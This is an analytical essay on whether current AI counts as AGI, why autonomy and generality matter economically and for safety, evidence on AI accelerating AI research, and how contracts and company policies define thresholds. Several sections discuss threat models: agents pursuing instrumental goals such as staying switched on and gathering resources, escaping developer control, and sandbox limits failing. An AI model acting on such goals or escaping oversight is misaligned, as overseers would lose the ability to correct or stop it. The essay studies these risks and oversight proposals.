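In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current AI has general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say that any exact threshold is arbitrary and that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people.

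In response to the objection that models lack agency, they agree that current models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do", and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task. But in their view "intelligence does not require autonomy". They give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when somebody asks. They would count this answer-only system as intelligent.

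Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, thought this reply dismissed the objection too quickly. Conner considers it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting while pursuing them. The oracle example shows only that accurate answers don't require initiative. It also fits badly with Chen and colleagues' starting definition, because many human cognitive tasks do require initiative. For example, a scientist who notices an odd reading and decides, without being asked, to drop the planned experiment is doing a cognitive task.

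Chen and colleagues say that demanding a body shows a bias towards humans, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Another reader, Daniel Story, similarly points out that their own definition uses human abilities as the standard, so the alien could be intelligent without being an AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, also criticises them for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

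They also defend models against the charge of learning inefficiently. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, repeated the charge in September, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up a new game, the one who learned chess in a year would probably master it sooner, and general intelligence is partly about how well a system handles new tasks.

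In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them doesn't establish general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had accepted a version of this point. They wrote that a person who passes a law exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, whereas developers often tune a model to the kinds of question on the exam.

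### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less definite than many headlines suggested. At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he said that people might look back on this period as the time AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

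When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

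Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He plainly did, and although that doesn't make him wrong, his earlier statements are a better reason for doubt. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of an agent called OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, but a system that is an AGI only for certain tasks isn't general.

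Neither man defined AGI. Astra's results on Epoch's tasks suggest that it falls short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Two Australian specialists told Information Age why they were unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra can't. He is probably right, since an eight-year-old can load a washing machine, which a later version of Astra never managed with its simulated robot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to test a claim against, which would also make it impossible to show that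 Astra isn't an AGI.

Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He also finds that it lacks a creative spark. His first remark is an odd argument against AGI, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at least as general as he is. The lack of creativity is the real objection, but one user's impression is weak evidence for it.

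### Astra and the tests researchers have proposed

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and Astra had no direct result on many of the proposed tests. The table includes some of these tests, with the nearest evidence where a direct result is missing.

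| Test | What the system must do | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Converse like a person | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Coffee Test (Wozniak) | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | No direct result; it tidied an unfamiliar kitchen using ready-made robot skills |
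| Employment Test (Nilsson) | Do the jobs people are paid for | No direct result; its work fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten | One or two at most |

The ARC-AGI-3 result comes closest to a pass. The Society also lists scores that OpenAI reported, including 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam would be a large improvement on the June results if OpenAI scored it the same way. These percentages are useful for comparing models, but none of the three tests has an agreed score at which a system counts as an AGI.

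The Society also warns about which system deserves the credit. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The result shows what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not that Astra could have found the proof.

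### The ten-task test

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence that AI is general. A competent professional could do some of them, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Others require writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay or making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

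The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, on the day Astra came out, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. An anonymous news digest, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he later credited Astra with one or two. The digest is a weak source, but the figure is believable because Astra has done something close to two of the tasks: turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and learning almost any new video game within hours.

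Failing this test doesn't show that a system is less general than a person, because hardly anyone alive could do eight of the ten tasks. Forrester, a consultancy, objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of them look more like superintelligence. Passing would be more informative, since a system that did so would be hard to dismiss. Forrester's own view, that AGI is already here but barely competent, is close to what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023.

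### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Unlike Brockman and Huang, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, began with a definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, he says, most actual jobs. Even by this limited standard, he called Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI in November, because it was still well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

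One of Mollick's trials resembled a small version of Suleyman's test. He asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%.

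Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan at the end of a semester. He stopped before the business opened because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return. The trial therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it could run one. Mollick guesses that models are "likely not there yet" if AGI means consistently running a business independently.

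In another trial, Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on all 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not find any of them on its own. This matters little when a user is there to point out problems, but it is a weakness in a model working alone, as the freelance projects also showed.

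### What the disagreements are about

| Claim | Critic | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots were AGI by 2023 | Morris and colleagues | The level: whether unreliable work counts |
| Current models have general intelligence (*Nature*) | Conner | Independence: whether a system must form its own goals |
| Current models have general intelligence (*Nature*) | Marcus | The facts: whether benchmark success carries over to other tasks |
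| Astra began the AGI era | Walsh | Mainly the level: whether it must match every human ability |
| AGI has arrived with Astra | Johnson | Whether the claim has a testable meaning |

Bach's complaint concerns how much training text a system needed to become capable, so it doesn't fit any of these categories. It is closest to Chollet's definition.

Marcus's objection is the easiest to settle by testing. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected many problems with open-ended work, and Epoch's tests a month later supported this prediction, at least for one research group's tasks. If a later model did such work reliably across many fields, he would have to drop the objection or raise his standard.

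Agüera y Arcas and Walsh disagree about what AGI requires, so more testing wouldn't resolve their dispute. Both could accept that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and that its successor failed to get any laundry into the machine. Agüera y Arcas considers a model general if it can attempt both tasks, and treats failure at one as a lack of skill rather than of generality. Walsh thinks a system that can't do what a child can do hasn't matched human abilities, however good it is at mathematics.

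## Why is independence across many purposes treated as a threshold?

A system that was both general and independent could take over a whole process from people, while today's models mostly take over parts of one. This difference matters whether or not the system is called an AGI. It matters to the economy because work that waits for a person can go only so fast, and for safety because a person who has to approve each step can stop a bad one. It also matters for the pace of AI progress because such a system could take over the development of better AI.

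### The part that people still do

Suppose an engineering firm needs 100 hours to design a footbridge. AI takes over 90 of them, and a person still spends the other 10 checking the design and talking to the client. If the AI works ten times as fast as the staff did, its share shrinks to 9 hours and the whole job takes 19, about 5.3 times as fast as before. If the AI works a thousand times as fast, its share takes about five minutes, but the person still needs 10 hours, so the job can't become more than ten times as fast however much the AI speeds up.

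Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If s is the share of the original time that stays human, and k is how many times faster the AI does the rest, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

| Share of time that stays human | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
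| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

If AI also took over the last tenth of the work, which humans still do, the firm would become less than twice as fast with the slowest of these AI systems, but about a hundred times as fast with the fastest. The remaining human work therefore matters more as AI improves. Hiring more engineers doesn't remove the limit. The firm could design more bridges at once, but each engineer could still handle at most ten times as many as before.

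Breadth matters because the last tenth of the work is rarely a single task. The engineer might notice that the client's drawings disagree, call a supplier, and explain a delay. A narrow program could take over only one of those tasks. A broad system that waited for approval at every step would still need the engineer. People have no work left to do only if the system can do all the remaining tasks and is allowed to do them alone.

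Waiting also slows work down, however. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, a planning authority may have to give neighbours time to object, and the client's board might meet once a month. If such delays made up a tenth of the original schedule, automating every engineer could make the project at most ten times faster. Drug development is a more extreme case, because a trial may need to follow patients for two years.

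Defenders of the economic argument can reply that these delays vary between industries and that people can shorten some of them. For example, a board could let software approve routine designs. The objection does show that not all production would speed up without limit once machines could do every job. It applies much less to work done almost entirely on computers, including much of AI research.

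### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system acts without anyone checking each step. A general one can look for routes to its goal in any field, including fields its developers never thought to guard. If it is also more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to stop it. Aguirre adds that developers can't reliably predict what such a system will do, because they train it to score well on a measure of success rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions.

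If a system lacks any one of these properties, people can intervene. A chess engine can only play chess. A brilliant system that only gives advice needs someone to act on that advice. People would probably notice a clumsy general agent and switch it off. Aguirre points out that humans are effective because they have all three properties, and that a machine with all three could replace them wholesale. Some of the danger would remain even if the machine did exactly what its owners wanted, since a few companies or governments could use it to concentrate power.

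One objection is that narrow systems can also do enormous harm. Adewumi and colleagues, who oppose full autonomy, think autonomous weapons without responsible human oversight are enough to threaten humanity's existence. The weapons would only have to adapt to their surroundings, not develop objectives of their own. The answer-only system discussed earlier has no autonomy, but it could still help somebody start a pandemic.

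Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous but treats those dangers as ones that governments can manage, like those of other powerful technologies, because people still control the tools. That is a fair reply about losing control of AI, the essay's main concern. But a pandemic would kill people whether or not somebody controlled the system that helped cause it.

### Capable systems without agency

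If the problem is combining intelligence with agency, developers could build intelligent systems without agency. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Asked whether a footbridge would hold a crowd, it would estimate the chance of collapse without trying to please the engineer or get the bridge built.

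This design is meant to avoid instrumental goals. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to stay switched on and to gather money, access or computing power, because these help with nearly everything. A system with no goals in the world has no such reasons, however intelligent it is. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. It is an open question whether developers can train a system this capable without it acquiring goals along the way.

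Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face reach a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set. They compared how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and found that the risks to people increase with autonomy. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported some 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

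Their top level is much closer to current products than Adewumi and colleagues' version of full autonomy, in which a system develops its own objectives. A coding agent on automatic approval already writes and runs new code. It is supposed to stay within its sandbox, but the 2026 test incidents showed how a configuration mistake can remove such a limit. The missile example is less conclusive than it looks, because a person is a useful check only when paying attention. Someone who approves 300 routine commands in a day may well approve one that deletes the company's records.

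The best-known objection to all these proposals is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen gives two reasons why people will turn useful tools into agents. A tool that waits for a person is slower and more expensive than an agent that acts at once, so a firm that keeps a person involved will lose business to one that lets the agent act alone. An agent may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which information to collect, which experiments to run and which problems to give more computation.

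Events since 2016 mostly support Branwen's argument. Within a few years, developers had turned language models into agents, which takes little work because a simple loop can carry out a model's answers. Experienced users also give Claude Code more freedom than beginners do.

However, commercial pressure doesn't determine what people will do. Airlines still put two pilots in a passenger jet, although the autopilot does most of the flying, because the law requires it and passengers expect it. Similar rules could preserve a market for AI tools if most countries enforced them. Bengio and colleagues' supervising system is less vulnerable to the objection than a ban on agents, because its design assumes that agents will exist. It would still have to evaluate actions quickly enough that companies didn't switch it off to save time.

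### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler questions whether broad ability requires a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services when people need them. Together, the services could do almost anything, but no single one would have long-term goals or control over the rest.

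For the footbridge, one service could calculate the loads, another could draw the plans and a third could check both, while the engineer decided what to build. People would get a broad range of capabilities without handing the whole project to a single system. Drexler applies the same idea to AI research, where services could automate each stage of development without any system rewriting itself.

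The difficulty is coordination. Somebody has to decide which service to use, notice when two results conflict, and change the plan. If the engineer does this, the human share of the work limits the speed, as in the economic argument. If an AI does it, that AI starts to look like the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid, even if each service below it remains limited.

Developers have also found it easier to train one broad model than thousands of separate ones, which counts against Drexler's forecast. But his design partly survives in software built around broad models, where the coordinating programs described earlier hand short, limited jobs to other agents. A company could keep those limits strict and give the coordinator a fixed budget and a deadline, so there are more options between one unrestricted agent and full human control than the safety debate sometimes suggests.

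### AI that builds better AI

AI research consists largely of reading, having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A system that could do all of this could help build a better system, which could then do the research faster. People call this recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automating the research would compress many years of progress into months.

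The conclusion doesn't follow from automation alone, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates only while research speed grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation needs 1.25 times as much work, it will take ten months, and the one after it will take a little over eight if both ratios hold. If the next generation needs 1.8 times as much work instead, it will take more than 14 months, and progress will slow even though AI is helping.

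Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a model that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait for a training run to finish. This is the same as the economic objection about physical limits. Supporters of the argument can reply that better researchers would choose more informative experiments and run them with less computing power. How much this would help is a factual question, and the AI companies have most of the evidence.

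### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study gives the most detailed public account of whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the scores included those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

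METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main measurement came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
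| Alternative ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Lewis's objection to Epoch's scale also applies here, because a claim that progress has doubled depends on the size of the steps between scores. METR adds that the newest models are near the top of many of the benchmarks.

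METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

New training methods are one possible explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four measures and linked it to reasoning models. It coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. But the first reasoning models came out about six months into METR's comparison period, so that period's rate already includes some of their effect, and they can't easily explain all of a further acceleration after October 2025.

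Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said this could help other developers speed up. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities.

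The index results support some acceleration at Anthropic, with a wide margin of error. The claim that AI caused most of it is harder to assess, because readers can't see the evidence and have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR discloses that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for the finding, which is one reason to take it seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a rate of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

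METR found that the models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People were still directing that work when the acceleration occurred.

### How much faster must researchers work?

To double the overall rate of progress, AI has to do much more than double the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and find better methods. If each source had supplied half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate.

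Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to a gain of about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A gain of ten means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help them more than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

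Other estimates of the speedup needed to double AI progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would need to work about five times as fast, and suggests that a model from the AI Futures Project would put the figure at around eight. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take an improvement about ten times larger than it was observing, which the Redwood article takes to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast. Staff reports of working faster are therefore a poor way to judge how fast the models are improving.

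In July, METR (2026) published another estimate, based on an eightfold increase in the amount of code produced at Anthropic. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and the work followed the same kind of formula, their total output would have risen by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Amdahl's law would allow at most a doubling, because the non-coding half of the work would still take people as long as before.

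Thomas Kwa, who made the calculation, argues that the increase is evidence against such a strict bottleneck. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, researchers freed from coding would have only twice as much time for the other work, so they would need at most twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, they must have changed how they work or written code that added little. One reader replied to Kwa that they had seen something like the second possibility in a team that could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusions.

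Cotra says that if the speed-up continues to build on itself, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a slower forecast from Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled them out. A year of faster progress is also limited evidence for predicting that the speed-up will keep building on itself.

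### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

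In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker sense than one that requires AI to do all the research itself.

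Both statements could be true. AI might make each researcher faster without visibly changing the overall rate, for the reasons Cotra gives, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between the statements. The October account is better evidence because it includes measurements. The November article also mentions a faster release schedule, but that shows little about the size of the improvements, since a company can divide the same progress into more releases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be at different stages, and METR's finding about one company shouldn't be generalized to the whole industry.

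### Does anything happen at the line?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would not be a milestone. They made the case in a May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (republished by Machine Learning Times, 2025), after the release of OpenAI's o3 renewed debate about whether AGI had arrived. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), they deny that AGI is a clear or actionable threshold because AI's main effects will depend on how it spreads over a long period.

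They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. The first atomic explosion showed everyone present that the weapon worked, and its military importance was immediate. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, a hospital would still have to decide which tasks to give it, connect it to patients' records, retrain staff and work out who was liable for mistakes. In an interview described by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to unfold. Early factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came after they rearranged the factory around small motors on each machine.

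This is a strong objection to the view that the economy will change on the day a model passes a test. It applies less well to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research before selling it. An agent that escaped its developer's control wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it either. A general and independent system might also speed up its own adoption, because it could do the work of connecting software to old records.

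The economic argument doesn't depend on a sharp line. If an AI works 100 times as fast as people, cutting the human share of a job from 10% to 5% raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to 17. Cutting it to 1% raises the speed-up to about 50 times, and removing it gives 100. The gains get steeper as the human share shrinks, but without a sudden jump at the end. Even with no human share, the speed-up would be unlimited only if the machine were infinitely fast. Different jobs will also lose their last human part at different times, which would make the change across the whole economy more gradual.

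Self-improvement can also begin before machines do all the research. METR found an acceleration while people still directed the most important work. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. There may still be a tipping point, after which each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next. But a lab could reach that point before its models were fully general or independent, or still not reach it once they were, because it depends on rates of progress.

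Such a point would be hard to recognise even with access to a company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but concludes only that the models had "plausibly" crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The safety argument needs a sharp line more than the others do, mainly for practical reasons. The danger can rise gradually, as Mitchell and colleagues found when they compared levels of autonomy. But Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building certain systems, and companies have to know in advance which systems those are. Losing control could also be irreversible. People can learn from their mistakes as long as they can switch a system off and correct it, but nobody can be sure beforehand which increase in ability or independence would end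 that. It would make sense to set the legal limit well before that point, even if the exact place was somewhat arbitrary. Drink-driving laws also set an exact limit, although the danger increases with every drink.

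## How do contracts, company policies and laws draw the line?

A rule that refers to AGI has to specify who decides whether a system qualifies and what happens if it does. For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with terms that depended on AGI, but they then replaced that condition with fixed dates. The rules that are easiest to apply to a particular model use criteria that are simpler to check, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

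### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI's 36-page agreement from 2019 became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses the same definition in the plural. The exhibit contradicts Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), which states that the contract never defined the term.

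OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. According to VentureBeat, such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which would keep its rights only to earlier technology. Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit everyone. Investors could profit until OpenAI reached AGI, but no single company should own the technology from then on.

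This gave the decision to the side that stood to gain from it, which Siegler calls a huge conflict of interest. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025), and the definition was too loose to settle such a dispute. OpenAI used an even looser definition in an April 2025 court filing against Musk, where no payment depended on the wording. The filing described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans" (OpenAI, 2025), which doesn't specify the tasks and so, read literally, includes a pocket calculator because it outperforms humans at arithmetic.

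A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test. The companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, or about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from a report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The companies' 2025 and 2026 announcements do not mention the test.

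Profit is easier to count than valuable work, but it doesn't measure breadth or independence. A narrow program that chose advertisements extremely well might earn enough to pass, while competition might keep the price of a system that could do any job too low for it to qualify. The word "ability" is also open to dispute, because a system could be capable of earning $100 billion long before it did.

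The clause changed in October 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. OpenAI risked losing up to $10 billion if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, the company could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would also lose much less than before if OpenAI declared AGI.

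| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, even for models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

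One of the 2025 terms used computing power as a stand-in for AGI. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI said only that these were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Engineers can measure computing power during training, before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do.

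The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give its criteria. Siegler asked how experts could define AGI when nobody else, including the two companies, could. In a joint statement published by Microsoft in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it remained the same. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't use the term AGI. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. In September, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports this conclusion.

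According to Huxiu, three OpenAI executives gave different answers within ten days that month about whether the company had reached AGI. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Altman said the company wasn't quite there, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had come 80% of the way. Under the 2025 terms, the panel would have faced this disagreement, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could have depended on which executive was right.

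Fixed dates avoid this problem, but they don't serve the clause's original purpose. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 even if OpenAI builds something its founders would have considered too important for one company to own.

### Company thresholds for AI research

The leading AI companies publish safety policies that call for extra precautions once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. They revise these policies often, and the summaries below use the 2025 versions.

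| Company | Lower or first threshold | Higher or second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | AI progress speeds up so much that two years' worth, at the 2018–2024 rate, takes one year |
| OpenAI | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
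| Google DeepMind | People have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially | A model could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

Anthropic's thresholds called for better protection against model theft and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Google DeepMind's also call for stronger security. At OpenAI's higher threshold, the company would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

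The thresholds mix full automation, which requires independence, with acceleration, which doesn't. A company could double its rate of progress with models that waited for approval at every step, if they made its staff fast enough. No threshold measures generality directly, although AI research involves enough kinds of work that a very narrow system couldn't automate it.

OpenAI used to track independence more broadly. Its first framework, from 2023, set thresholds for "model autonomy". The 2025 version replaced them with thresholds for self-improvement and moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research, which have no thresholds.

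In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, but that doesn't by itself show that the threshold was met, because the threshold's baseline is 2018 to 2024.

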